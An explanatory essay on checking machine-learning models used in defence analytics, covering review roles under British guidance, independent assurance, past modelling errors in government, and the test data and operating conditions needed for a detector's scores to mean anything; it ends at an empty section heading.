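# Quality assurance and human oversight of AI models in defence analytics projects

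## What defence analytics models do and what it means to check them

Defence analytics uses data and calculation to answer practical questions for armed forces, such as which vehicles are at an airfield or how many fuel pumps to order for next year. Analysts have long done this with spreadsheets and statistics. Many now also use machine-learning models, which are programs that get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Such a model is decision support when its output informs a person's decision and the model does not itself act.

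Palantir's Maven Smart System, one of the largest such systems, combines imagery, intelligence and other data for American commanders. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures measure use and pace, but not how often the system's outputs were right.

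Software that helps to choose targets leaves a person to decide what to do with its output, whereas an autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without any further decision by a human operator. The two are easy to confuse. The distinction does not depend on the amount of harm at stake, since a wrong entry on a target list can kill as many people as a stray missile. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive for projects that include AI, draws a related distinction between robotic and autonomous systems, which are typically physical platforms that move, and digital systems, which take in data and pass information to a human or another system. The ministry admits that this distinction is blurred. A detection model on a headquarters server is a digital system, but the same model becomes part of an autonomous weapon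 if it is installed in an attack drone that steers itself at whatever the model detects.

### Four uses

Object detection means finding and labelling things in images. Software typically cuts a large satellite picture into small tiles, the model scores each tile, and tiles that score above a threshold go to an analyst. Project Maven began with this kind of work in 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it as a way to point analysts to objects and unusual activity in near real time. It is one of 378 AI uses that the Department of Defense had reported by February 2026, according to the GAO.

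Logistics forecasting is less visible and affects more of the force. The US Defense Logistics Agency buys most of the consumable items that the American forces use, about five million in all, from clothing to repair parts. Four in five of these average no orders in a year, which makes demand hard to predict. Bella (2026), in *Transforming defense logistics planning*, reports that reusing past demand as the forecast gives 50% accuracy, three points better than the agency's published forecast. In 2024 a team at the agency tried a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on ten years of purchasing records to estimate how long suppliers would take to deliver. In March 2025 planners changed 165,000 delivery times based on its estimates, though they made exceptions where colleagues would not accept the new figure. By then the agency had more than 55 AI models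 in production, testing or use, according to Reece (2025), in *AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support*.

A course of action is a plan in outline, for example which aircraft should strike which targets with which weapons. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and their faults were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, gives the example of infrared-guided weapons chosen for a day when the weather did not suit them. The programmers had had two weeks to build the tools. In the next experiment, DASH-3, 97% of the plans from the best AI tools were viable and tactically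 valid, compared with 48% of those from human planners, Nellis Air Force Base reported. This comparison somewhat favours the AI tools because it sets the best of them against typical staff work. Even so, people checking an AI plan cannot assume that a human plan would be sound.

The fourth use is summary and drafting by a large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon hub for commercial AI tools that opened in December 2025, has about 1.5 million users, and officials have used it to draft reports to Congress, according to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*. The CIA has produced an intelligence report with no human involvement in the writing, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). That report is still decision support, because a reader decides what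 to do about it. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing ask how anyone could verify that such summaries are objective and traceable to their sources.

The British directive explicitly covers object detection, logistics planning and course-of-action tools. It excludes common office assistants when the material they produce poses little risk. The directive may therefore apply to a language model when it is used to summarise intelligence for a commander, but not when the same model is used to tidy a memo.

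### Why nobody can read a learned model for its mistakes

Suppose a planner writes a calculation that estimates delivery times by averaging the last five deliveries and adding two weeks if the supplier is abroad. If an estimate is absurdly high, a reviewer can go through the lines and find that someone typed 20 instead of 2. Correcting that line fixes the error in every later estimate.

A learned model is built differently. The programmer writes a training procedure and supplies examples with known answers, such as thousands of image tiles that people have labelled "launcher" or "no launcher". In the neural networks usually used for this work, the procedure starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, runs an example through them, compares the output with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The result is a file of perhaps millions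 of numbers and a short program that multiplies and adds them. That program may contain no mistakes even if the model takes a fuel lorry for a launcher. No line in it describes what a launcher looks like, so there is no line to correct. The cause may lie in the training pictures or in the particular values the numbers happened to reach during training.

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guidance on the quality of analysis, uses the term "black box" for models whose workings are hidden or hard to explain. The term covers some ordinary software, because the supplier keeps the code secret, but it does not cover machine-learning models that are easy to inspect, such as a decision tree small enough to fit on a page.

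In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it and back up again. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that with machine learning this chain often breaks in the lower stages, and asks teams to show instead that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. It also accepts that explaining a single output in human terms can be impossible, and relies on testing to establish how well the system performs overall. This is reasonable, but it makes assurance depend almost entirely on the tests, so reviewers who cannot inspect the model's reasoning need to know that the test cases resemble those the model will meet in use.

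### A launcher detector and its two kinds of error

A hypothetical model searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. It screens 10,000 image tiles a day, of which about 10 contain a launcher. It flags 95% of the tiles that contain a launcher and wrongly flags 1% of the tiles that do not. An analyst opens each flagged tile, judges whether the flag is right and reports to a commander's staff, but nobody routinely opens the unflagged tiles.

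A miss is a tile that contains a launcher but that the model does not flag, and a false alarm is a flagged tile with no launcher. A miss leaves a launcher unreported. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time or, if the analyst accepts it, may lead to an attack on a lorry park. Lowering the threshold for a flag makes the model miss fewer launchers but raise more false alarms.

A single "accuracy" figure is therefore not very informative. A useless model that never flagged anything would still be right about nearly every tile. The 95% and the 1% avoid this problem because the first is measured only on tiles with launchers and the second only on tiles without. The share of flags that are correct is a different figure, which also depends on how rare launchers are.

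The same two errors take different forms in the other uses. A forecast can lead to too much stock or too little. A planning tool can propose a plan that will not work or miss one that would. A summary can include a claim that its sources do not support or omit an important report.

### Terms that people confuse

Verification is checking that a model meets its specification. Validation is checking that it meets its users' actual needs in the conditions where they will use it. The UK Ministry of Defence repeats an old engineers' formula for the two, "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing". Machine-learning engineers confusingly use "validation set" for the data on which they tune a model, which is unrelated to validation in this sense.

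The Defense Logistics Agency forecasts what customers will order, and such forecasts can pass verification while misrepresenting demand. Bella imagines a part for which demand inside the Army is a steady ten a week, but which the Army orders from the agency in one batch of 130 each quarter. A forecast that got the size and date of every batch right would pass verification perfectly, but it would present steady demand as four bursts a year. The agency and its suppliers would then hold stock and schedule production for those bursts. If soldiers began to use the part twice as fast in the second week of a quarter, the order history would not show the change until the next batch. Testing against past orders cannot reveal this problem, because the forecast should predict demand inside the Army rather than the Army's orders.

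The agency's remedy is to get the Army's internal figures. In simulations with parts for the Bradley fighting vehicle, using those figures improved forecast accuracy by 8% for fast-moving items but did not improve it for almost 80% of items.

Quality control is the inspection of particular outputs, such as when a second analyst re-examines a sample of today's flagged tiles. Quality assurance is the planned work, over the whole life of a project, that gives grounds for believing a model is fit for its purpose. It includes these inspections, as well as the first conversation about what the commander needs to know, the choice of training images, the tests, the record of known weaknesses and the decision to withdraw the model. The Government Analysis Function includes testing by the analyst, peer review and comparison with independent sources among assurance activities, and divides the work among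 four roles. Assurance has to be planned early because inspecting a sample of outputs in July, for example, cannot show whether the detector will work in snow.

Human oversight means arrangements by which people can understand, question, correct or stop a model's influence on a decision. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a fictional British teaching case that came out of work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, illustrates how a person can be accountable without the information needed for effective oversight. A commander under time pressure launches a strike on a system's recommendation. The system's data about civilian movements are flawed, the screen shows no warning, and civilians die. The commander has the power to refuse, so oversight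 formally exists, but has no information that would prompt a refusal. The case still holds the commander ultimately accountable, while the developer is responsible for the system's accuracy and the military organisation for training and rules of use.

### Why errors in advice are hard to notice

Errors in a model's advice are harder to notice than those of a self-driving vehicle, which visibly ends up in the ditch when it misjudges a bend. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that the output of digital systems is typically not physical, so their incorrect behaviour "may be more subtle", and gives credible but false text from language models as its example. Another example is the DASH-2 plan with the wrong weapons for the weather, where a reader has to know both the forecast and the sensor to spot the fault. It is also hard to say afterwards how much the advice contributed to a decision, because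 the decision-maker has read other things too. The ministry therefore asks teams to identify the operator's other sources of information, to gauge how far the AI influences the decision.

Checking a model's output against what actually happened can also take months or be impossible. According to Bella, 70% of the items that the Defense Logistics Agency stocks take more than six months to arrive from the supplier, so a bad delivery estimate can go unchecked for half a year. A rejected course of action can never be compared with its outcome, because nobody carries it out. The launcher detector's misses are harder to find than its false alarms. Analysts see every false alarm because it appears as a flagged tile, but a miss is in a tile that nobody opens, and the launcher may have moved by the next satellite pass.

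Omissions from a summary are similarly easy to miss, and adding an automatic checker does not necessarily expose them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied a language model that compared AI-written clinical notes with their transcripts. Its standing instructions were not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but explicitly telling the model to look for clinically significant omissions did. Although the study covered medical notes, the same difficulty is likely to arise with intelligence reports, because a person or model checking a summary line by line examines only what is in it.

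Secrecy excludes many of the people who might otherwise notice a model's errors. Under the British directive, a model built with classified data takes at least the same classification as the data, and sometimes a higher one, because a collection can reveal more than its parts. A university group without clearance cannot run its own tests on such a model. The UK Ministry of Defence promises and requires only as much transparency as security allows. Where it cannot give full visibility, it wants project teams to find other ways for people to understand the system well enough. Outsiders have to rely on what officials choose to tell them. The general who told reporters about the faulty DASH-2 plans did not describe the errors in detail or say how many of the ten plans were unusable.

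## Review stages and the independence of reviewers

Since few outsiders can examine a classified model, people who work for the ministry or its suppliers do most of the checking. The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book, written in response to a failure unrelated to defence or AI, sets out who should check what, and at which stage.

### The rail franchise and the Macpherson review

In 2012 the Department for Transport held a competition for the franchise to run passenger trains on the West Coast Main Line. Franchise companies have little money of their own, so the department could ask a bidder's parent company to promise a loan in case the franchise got into trouble. Officials estimated the size of these loans with a model they had built for another purpose, deciding how the operator and the state should share the effects of economic swings.

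Two mistakes made the loan figures too low. The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as cash sums that already allowed for inflation. This alone made the figures nearly 50% too low, according to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012). The model also cut revenue by about 1.4% for each 1% fall in national income, but the department had told bidders it would use 1.8% when it adjusted their forecasts. At 1.8%, the risk of default with the loans officials requested could have been about 30%, against a target of 4.4%.

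The inquiry into the cancelled InterCity West Coast franchise competition found no record that anyone had audited the model, although interviewees recalled an internal review. Outside lawyers and technical advisers had raised concerns about how the department set the loans, but the minister who approved the award never got a full and accurate account. Pressure to finish on time outweighed the warnings. The department announced a winner in August and cancelled the competition in October. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* lists costs of at least £8.9 million for staff, lawyers and advisers.

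The heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to review the models on which government relied. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 "business critical" models, roughly those that drive large spending decisions, are essential to a department's plans or could do serious damage if wrong. The Ministry of Defence had 11% of them. All the models had had some developer testing or peer review, but only about a third had been formally audited. Macpherson did not consider this a failing, because audits are expensive and many models do not need one. Many interviewees saw lack of time as the biggest obstacle to good checking. He recommended that each model have one named senior owner, and that officials say openly when a deadline has cut checking short.

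According to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the Treasury set up a working group to write guidance. The resulting AQuA Book came out in 2015, and its second edition, in 2025, added advice on AI and other black-box models.

### The launcher detector in four stages

The procedure divides the work among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it independently, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. A team can fill any of these roles, provided that one person is accountable for it. For example, the head of an intelligence branch might commission the launcher detector, a data scientist might lead the team that builds it, a data scientist from another unit might assure it, and the headquarters' chief analyst might approve it.

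During engagement and scoping, the commissioner and the analyst agree on the question. The branch head may have asked only for a model that finds launchers, but the analyst needs to know which launchers, in what terrain, from which satellites, how soon after each image arrives, and how many misses are tolerable. If there are ten launchers a day to find, a model that flags 95% of them misses about one every two days. That may be acceptable if the model only helps analysts choose which images to open first, but not if a commander plans to send convoys down any road where it has flagged nothing. The analyst writes the answers into a specification, which the commissioner signs. The assurer may check that the two have understood the problem properly, and the approver makes sure that there are people and plans for the assurance. If the commissioner wants a black-box model, the discussion should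 also cover whether such a model suits the problem and whether the organisation has the skills to maintain it.

At the design stage the analyst turns the specification into a plan covering the method, data, software and tests. The commissioner confirms that the plan would meet the need and signs the design document. The assurer reads it to see whether the promised checks will be possible. If the plan uses every labelled image for training, for example, the assurer will have none left to test with. The approver often has little to do at this point, but on business-critical work may confirm that the team has followed the organisation's procedures.

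The Government Analysis Function puts more weight on design when the model is a black box. A reviewer cannot make up for a poor plan by reading the finished model. The analyst should therefore define exactly what the model will predict, assess the data (including any used by a supplier to train a ready-made model), look up how others have tackled similar problems, and consider when the model will need retraining. The analyst should also consider automatic checks for odd behaviour and a review by outside academics or an ethics committee.

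In the analysis stage, the analyst builds and tests the detector. The assurer reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors to the analyst, sometimes over several rounds. The official list of verification techniques ranges from informal reading by colleagues to mathematical proof, but some are of little use here. For example, tracing inputs through to the result works for a budget formula but not for a learned model. The assurer can still read the program that cuts the images into tiles, and can test the detector on awkward cases such as a blank tile or a launcher that straddles two tiles. Validation needs the users, so the image analysts who will use the detector's flags should take part.

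The assurer should look closely at substitute data. If the team has few pictures of an enemy launcher, it may train the model on pictures of a similar friendly vehicle. The Government Analysis Function allows this, but wants the analyst to explore how much uncertainty the substitution adds and to record the choice so that the assurer can check it. Meanwhile, the commissioner answers questions and reviews changes to the plan, such as dropping a satellite whose images turn out too blurred, and the approver tracks progress.

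At delivery and sign-off, the assurer shows the approver what the team and the assurer have checked and what they found. The approver questions this evidence and approves the work or sends it back. Since the approver does not normally test the detector again, the approval is only as reliable as the assurer's evidence. With a black-box model, the approver also confirms that the team has dealt with the ethical and other risks, and may require regular reports on whether the model still works. The commissioner accepts the detector and should use it only within its stated limits. Sign-off concerns the quality of the analysis. In British defence, permission to use an AI model is a separate decision.

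Each stage leaves documents behind. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Document | Stage | What it records | Possible entry for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engagement and scoping | The question, its limits, deadlines, acceptable risk and required level of assurance | Find truck-mounted launchers in open ground in two named provinces, April to October |
| Design document | Design | Method, inputs, software and planned checks | Send a warning if the number of flags in a day doubles |
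| Assumptions log | Mainly analysis | Each assumption, its likely effect and reliability, who made it and who signed it off | Few launchers are under camouflage nets; if this is wrong, misses will rise |
| Decisions log | Mainly analysis | Each decision, with its date, its reason and the people responsible | Leave out images that are more than a third cloud |
| Data log | Mainly analysis | The data used, with a risk assessment and sign-off | Labels for 2,000 tiles come from one trainee and need a second look |
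| Assurance statement | Delivery and sign-off | The checks done, known limitations and conditions of use | No tests on snow; do not use after 31 October without a new review |

The assurance statement is short but hard to write well. In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), a member of the team behind the 2025 edition says that explaining an analysis is often the hardest part, because readers need enough caveats for honesty but not so many that they cannot follow the explanation. In the detector's statement, the line about snow is probably the most important one for a commander to read.

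Only some of these duties are compulsory. The Government Analysis Function uses "shall" for a requirement that applies in all circumstances and "should" for a recommendation that a team can depart from if it explains why. The requirements include an independent check, the assurer's review of the analyst's tests, the analyst's description of the model's limitations and the approver's review of the evidence. The commissioner's signature on the specification is recommended, as is most of the advice on black-box models. A team could therefore build the detector without automatic warnings or a plan for retraining and still comply if it gave its reasons.

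Guidance on the risks of AI is also optional in the Department for Education's *Quality assurance maturity model*. Departments can use the model to rate their own practice as developing, good, better or best, with "good" as the recommended minimum. The criteria for a department's quality assurance framework include guidance on AI risks only under "best".

### How much checking is due

The Government Analysis Function requires assurance for every analysis, but does not want anyone to spend months on a simple one that will hardly affect a decision. A model needs more checking if it is complex, if the method is new, if errors would be costly or affect the public, or if people will use it for years. It needs less if it is one item in a broad body of evidence, although the evidence as a whole still needs checking. When a team reuses a model for a new purpose, it may have to confirm that the old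 data and assumptions still fit. When a team runs the same model repeatedly, the assurer should concentrate on the version in use and the data for each run.

A risk matrix plots how likely an error is against how bad its effect would be. The launcher detector's place on the matrix depends partly on how its output is used. An error does little harm if the detector supplies a rough monthly count of vehicles for a background paper, but the same error can kill people if it supplies candidates for a target list. The analyst can seldom change the effect, which depends on what the commissioner does with the output, and so has to reduce the likelihood of an error. One suitable expert may be enough to review a simple analysis, while a complex one may need outside reviewers even after thorough internal checks.

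The response depends on the level of risk. Low risk is tolerable. Medium risk requires new checks and the commissioner's agreement. If the risk is high, the team must act to make errors less likely or, if that is impossible, consider stopping the work or transferring the risk to someone else. If the project must still go ahead, the commissioner should fully understand the risk.

The estimate of likelihood is the weak point, because a team has to decide how much to test before the tests have shown how often the model goes wrong, and a new kind of model has no record to go by. It would be prudent to treat the likelihood as high until evidence shows otherwise. The factors also have no weights or thresholds, so two careful teams could place the same detector in different cells. The Defence Scientific Advisory Council's *The MOD Response to the Macpherson Review* (2014) found similar uncertainty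 in the ministry, where staff knew that there were several levels of assurance but were unsure how to choose among them. The council asked for more guidance and expected teams to record why they had chosen a level. The 2025 list of factors only partly meets the request for guidance.

### Who counts as an independent reviewer

A reviewer is independent, in the basic sense, if somebody else did the work under review. The rule that analyst and assurer are separate people has no exceptions, even for quick or simple jobs in which one person fills several of the other roles. For example, an analyst who left out cloudy images because they seemed useless is unlikely to test the detector on them, while someone who took no part in that decision is more likely to ask how it performs in bad weather.

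Beyond this minimum, independence is a matter of degree. The assurer might work at the next desk, in another unit, in another department or at an outside audit firm, and the distance should grow with the risk. Even official inquiries vary in their independence. The head of the Department for Transport's inquiry into the rail franchise was a non-executive member of the department's board and had attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bidders. He disclosed this and his findings were severe, but he still had a connection to the decision.

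The evidence for independent review is mostly professional experience. According to HM Treasury, almost all the organisations that discussed their practice with Macpherson's team stressed the value of a reviewer from outside the project. The team did not count the errors that outside reviewers found or compare their performance with that of reviewers from inside the project. Common sense also supports using outside reviewers, but there is no measurement of how much they help.

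#### A contractor who does everything

The Government Analysis Function explicitly allows a third party to act as analyst, assurer and approver at every stage. For example, a company could build the detector, its test department could assure it and its technical director could approve it. The analyst and assurer must still be different people, and the ministry remains accountable for ensuring that the company meets the requirements.

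Although the three are different people, they all work for a firm that wants the ministry to accept the model. A tester who reports a serious fault may delay a payment and embarrass a colleague. This arrangement may be good enough for a low-risk tool. For a detector that supplies a target list, the ministry would do better to appoint its own assurer, or one from another department or a university. Otherwise, its only direct part in the review is to have a commissioner, who may have no technical training, read documents written by the seller. The official guidance recommends joint risk assessments with the company for work commissioned from outside. These would help the commissioner know what to ask, but they do not replace tests by someone outside the company.

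When several companies work on a system, each part may be reviewed without anyone reviewing the whole. The Defence Scientific Advisory Council found in 2014 that when organisations worked together, it was not always clear who assured the modelling overall, and that in some instances the ministry had assurance only for the components. With the launcher detector, one supplier might show that the model finds launchers and another that the map display works. If the two use different coordinate systems, the map will put correctly detected launchers in the wrong place, and neither supplier's assurer will have had reason to check whether the coordinates match.

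#### A reviewer who cannot see inside

If the ministry buys a finished detector and appoints its own assurer with no tie to the seller, that reviewer is independent but may know very little about the model. The seller may keep the model's weights secret, but this matters less than not knowing the model's history: which images the seller used, who labelled them, what the developers tried and abandoned, and whether last month's update changed the model.

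A reviewer can still check a good deal without the seller's records. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (CDDO, 2025), from the government's Central Digital and Data Office, distinguishes testing the whole system, including its interfaces and infrastructure, from evaluating the model at its centre. The reviewer can test most of the system in the ordinary way, and can evaluate the model by running it on images with known answers. However, the reviewer cannot tell whether the seller trained the model on those images, in which case a good score means little. Fresh images from the ministry's own collection largely remove that doubt, but they do not show how the model will behave on kinds of image that nobody thought to include. A reviewer who knew the training data would know where to look for such gaps.

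A ministry can ask for this history in the contract, before it has paid, and would be unwise to assume that the seller has already tested and reviewed the model. In its 2013 survey, HM Treasury thought it reasonable to expect that an off-the-shelf model had been tested and internally peer reviewed. That is a reasonable guess about reputable suppliers of conventional software, but it is not evidence that a particular detector has been checked. The problem also arises within government. The Defence Scientific Advisory Council found models whose developers had handed them to users to maintain, and warned that those users might know too little to act as owners. Such owners can answer few of an assurer's questions, however cooperative they are.

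#### Urgent work

Some analysis is too urgent for all the quality assurance steps, for example when a commander wants the detector switched to a new region by the next morning. The Government Analysis Function recognises this and refers analysts to the Government Data Quality Hub's *Urgent data quality assurance guidance* (2021), which describes a minimum set of steps as a last resort, for use only where poor quality is a smaller risk than delay. Allowing urgent work to leave out steps is in tension with the requirements worded with "shall", which apply at all times. The most natural reading is that a team may shorten the design document or skip a meeting, but that a second person still has to check the result.

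Overnight, that person could spend an hour checking a hundred flagged tiles to see whether false alarms had soared in the new terrain, but checking a hundred unflagged tiles would reveal almost nothing about misses. With about ten launchers in 10,000 tiles, a random hundred would contain one only about one time in ten, even if the model had missed them all. The honest course is to tell the commander that the miss rate in the new region is unknown, and to say so in the assurance statement. Teams that are short of time should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner what remains. This extends Macpherson's recommendation about openness. The commander can then decide, for instance, to use the flags but not to treat their absence as evidence that an area is clear.

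It also matters who set the deadline. When a missile attack is expected in the morning, there is no choice about the deadline. The rail competition was rushed because the department had planned to get from invitation to award in about eight months, much less time than earlier complex competitions had taken. The test in the urgent guidance is to compare the risk of poor quality with the risk of acting slowly, and a date in a project plan does not by itself make delay dangerous.

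### The school funding error of 2023

The Department for Education made an expensive mistake despite having separate people and a settled procedure. The department uses a national formula to divide money among state schools in England, and each July it publishes provisional figures for the following year. Before publishing them, officials check that the total is affordable by multiplying each local authority's planned amount per pupil by its forecast number of pupils, adding up the results and comparing the sum with the national budget.

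In February 2023, the pupil forecast for 2024-25 still listed Cumbria, a local authority due to be abolished on 1 April, but the computer code already used the names of its two successors, Cumberland, and Westmorland and Furness. Because the names did not match, the calculation left out all the area's pupils. Wyman's *Independent review to assess the error made in the production* (2023) found that this made the estimated cost £370 million, or 0.62%, too low. The Department for Education issued corrected school funding allocations on 6 October, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2023). The planned increase per pupil fell from 2.7% to 1.9%, according to The Irish News' *Formal review ordered after DfE apologises for schools funding error* (2023).

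Officials had clearly flagged that the forecast used the old authority, but the request for the data had been informal and nobody gave the warning enough weight. The low total raised no suspicion because everyone expected pupil numbers to fall. Later checks, which included running the calculation twice, took the pupil numbers as given, so they could expose arithmetic errors but not the missing pupils.

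Wyman, who chaired the board of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, concluded that staff had followed a well-defined process that had worked in earlier years. But the quality assurance of the affordability calculation was too weak. The team had kept its strictest checks for the tables it would publish, and this calculation was internal, although the published figures depended on it. Wyman thought the stricter checks would almost certainly have found the error. He was judging with hindsight, as he partly acknowledged, but his view is plausible, since even comparing the pupil total with a known correct figure would have shown that something was wrong.

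The department had checked figures more thoroughly when they would get more publicity, not when errors in them could do more damage. A defence ministry that made the same mistake would check its most sensitive models least, because it publishes almost none of their output. The department's internal review proposed a better rule, which Wyman endorsed: if a critical model depends heavily on an input, producing that input is critical too. The review also proposed writing specifications for data requests and checking by hand as well as by computer. In *Independent report on quality assurance process*, a letter to Parliament's education committee, the department's top official accepted Wyman's recommendations in full (Acland-Hood, 2023).

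Wyman also warned that dual-building, in which two people build the same model separately and compare results, can in rare cases miss an error that both versions contain. For the most important models he suggested a different kind of check, such as working backwards from the outputs to see whether they reproduce the inputs.

The launcher detector could fail in the same way as the school calculation. Suppose a satellite operator renames one of its sensors. The program that prepares the tiles looks for the new name, but the image archive still uses the old one, so every picture from that sensor drops out. The analyst tests the detector on the remaining tiles, and it flags 95% of the launchers in them. The assurer, who is from another unit and has no stake in the project, tests it on tiles from the same program and gets the same result. Neither has made a mistake in testing, but the detector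 receives no images from the renamed sensor. The assurer would find the fault by asking the satellite operator how many images each sensor had sent and comparing that with the number that reached the model.

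## What test data must be like for a result to count

In the case of the renamed sensor, the analyst and the assurer both got a correct score for the tiles they had, but that score was a poor guide to the results the commander would get. A test score is evidence about images like those in the test and may mean little for other images.

Suppose the launcher detector finds an average of 95% of the launchers in its test images. Perhaps nine in ten of those launchers stood in open desert, where the detector finds 98%, and the rest stood beside trees, where it finds 68%. If the enemy then moves launchers until eight in ten stand beside trees, the detector will find only 74% of them, although its detection rate in each setting hasn't changed.

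### The Air Force experiment of 2021

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a severe failure of this kind in an experimental target-recognition program. At first the program worked with one sensor, which viewed the ground at a slant and searched for a lone surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then switched it to a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence that it was right was 90%. Simpson blamed the people who had chosen the training data, not the algorithm.

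The figures are rough, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the poor result. Military Times, which dates the case to 2021, reports that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The experiment is also too old to show how well current models perform when the angle changes. The 90% is still relevant because a model's confidence is also learned from its training examples, so on unfamiliar images it can be as wrong as the answer.

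Older figures for Maven show a similar fall. Military Times reports that, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. A commander who knew only the overall figure would have greatly overestimated Maven's accuracy in those conditions.

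### Writing down where the detector should work

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a model is meant to work. For a self-driving car, it might be motorways in daylight and dry weather. The team could write out the launcher detector's domain as follows, with test cases at and beyond each limit.

| Condition | Inside the domain | On the boundary | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
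| Sensor | Daylight cameras on two named satellites | The same cameras at their coarsest approved resolution | Radar, or a third satellite |
| Viewing angle | Up to 25 degrees from vertical | 24 to 26 degrees | 40 degrees |
| Terrain | Open ground in two named provinces | A launcher at the edge of an orchard | Forest or a town |
| Season | April to October | Frost in the last week of October | Snow |
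| Cloud | Up to a third of the image | Almost exactly a third | Half the image |
| Camouflage | Less than a quarter of the vehicle covered | About a quarter covered | A full net, or an inflatable decoy |
| Task | Choosing which tiles an analyst opens first | Ranking sites for a second satellite pass | Declaring a road free of launchers |

Software can enforce some of these limits. A satellite image normally comes with a record of its sensor, angle, date and place, so a short program can reject an image taken at 40 degrees or in December. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to constrain an AI system's behaviour to better quantify its risks, and lists limits of place, time and function as options. A program cannot enforce the camouflage limit this way, because a tile with a well-hidden launcher looks like an empty tile.

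The ministry's directive, JSP 936, is a little inconsistent about whether a team has to write all this down. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. It says teams "should" identify the domain of a digital system such as the detector, but "must" clearly define its operating context and explain it to operators and the people who own the risks. The stricter wording makes more sense, because the ministry also requires tests across the whole domain, and a team can't plan those without a description of it.

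A team that buys a civilian model can easily overlook that it was designed for particular conditions. For example, a detector sold to count lorries in commercial ports was designed for a setting where drivers do not hide their lorries and nobody builds plywood decoys. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, it requires the team to identify the "military delta", meaning the differences between military conditions and those the designers had in mind, and to test for any loss of performance. The rule does not formally cover software that only analyses images, but the reason for it applies equally.

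American officials use the term "operational envelope" for much the same idea. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a fictional targeting programme. It finds that the specific advice on AI, including how to describe operating conditions, comes mostly from supplementary guidance, so a programme office that read only the core testing rules would miss much of it.

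### The British rules on data

The ministry issued version 1.1 of JSP 936 in November 2024 and promised to review it at least every two years. It does not appear to have published a newer version. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since added a practitioner's handbook with templates for documenting models and systems, according to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*.

The directive divides the data for a machine-learning model into three sets. Developers use training data to build the model and test data to see whether it is good enough, and a separate team uses verification data to check it independently. Teams must produce all three sets separately. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing and giving part of that to outside testers.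 It calls their share an "independent test dataset", which corresponds to British verification data.

The ministry also wants the data to have four properties, including relevance, completeness and accuracy. Relevant data suit the task and the domain, which rules out photographs of launchers on parade in a capital city. Complete data cover the whole range of inputs and take account of real-world conditions, so a set with no images from May would be incomplete. Accurate data reflect the real application closely enough, which means that the images come from sensors like those in service and the labellers have drawn their boxes closely around the launcher.

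Balance is harder to judge. Only about one tile in a thousand contains a launcher, so a sample with the same proportion would give the detector very few to learn from. The ministry accepts that rare classes may need to be more common in the data than in the world. But the Department of Defense warns of "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes, and too few without them, reports giraffes where there are none. Extra launchers in a test set also make the share of correct flags much higher than it will be in use, so the team needs to report how it chose the tiles.

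Teams must assure and record the provenance of data from collection until they enter the model. The American guidebook recommends a "data card" that includes where the data came from, when and why they were collected, what the developers did to them and what flaws they have. With such a record, the assurer could check whether the same trainee labelled the detector's training and verification tiles, or whether both sets came from the same satellite pass.

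Several of the most useful rules are only recommendations. A team must keep the three sets separate and must test on the boundary of the domain as well as inside it. But the ministry only advises teams to demonstrate the four properties and, "where possible", to collect verification data separately from training data. The University of York is firmer on the last point and tells developers in its guidance to generate verification data independently. A separate team can judge independently, but if its data come from the developers' archive, they will share any faults the archive has.

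American practice was also unsettled when the guidebook appeared in February 2025. Department of Defense policy already required the data behind a model to be checked for correctness and fitness for the mission, then formally accepted for a specific use, but the department had not yet issued official guidance on how to comply. It expected its testers to insist on making the acceptance decision themselves for data used in independent tests.

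### How a poor detector gets a good score

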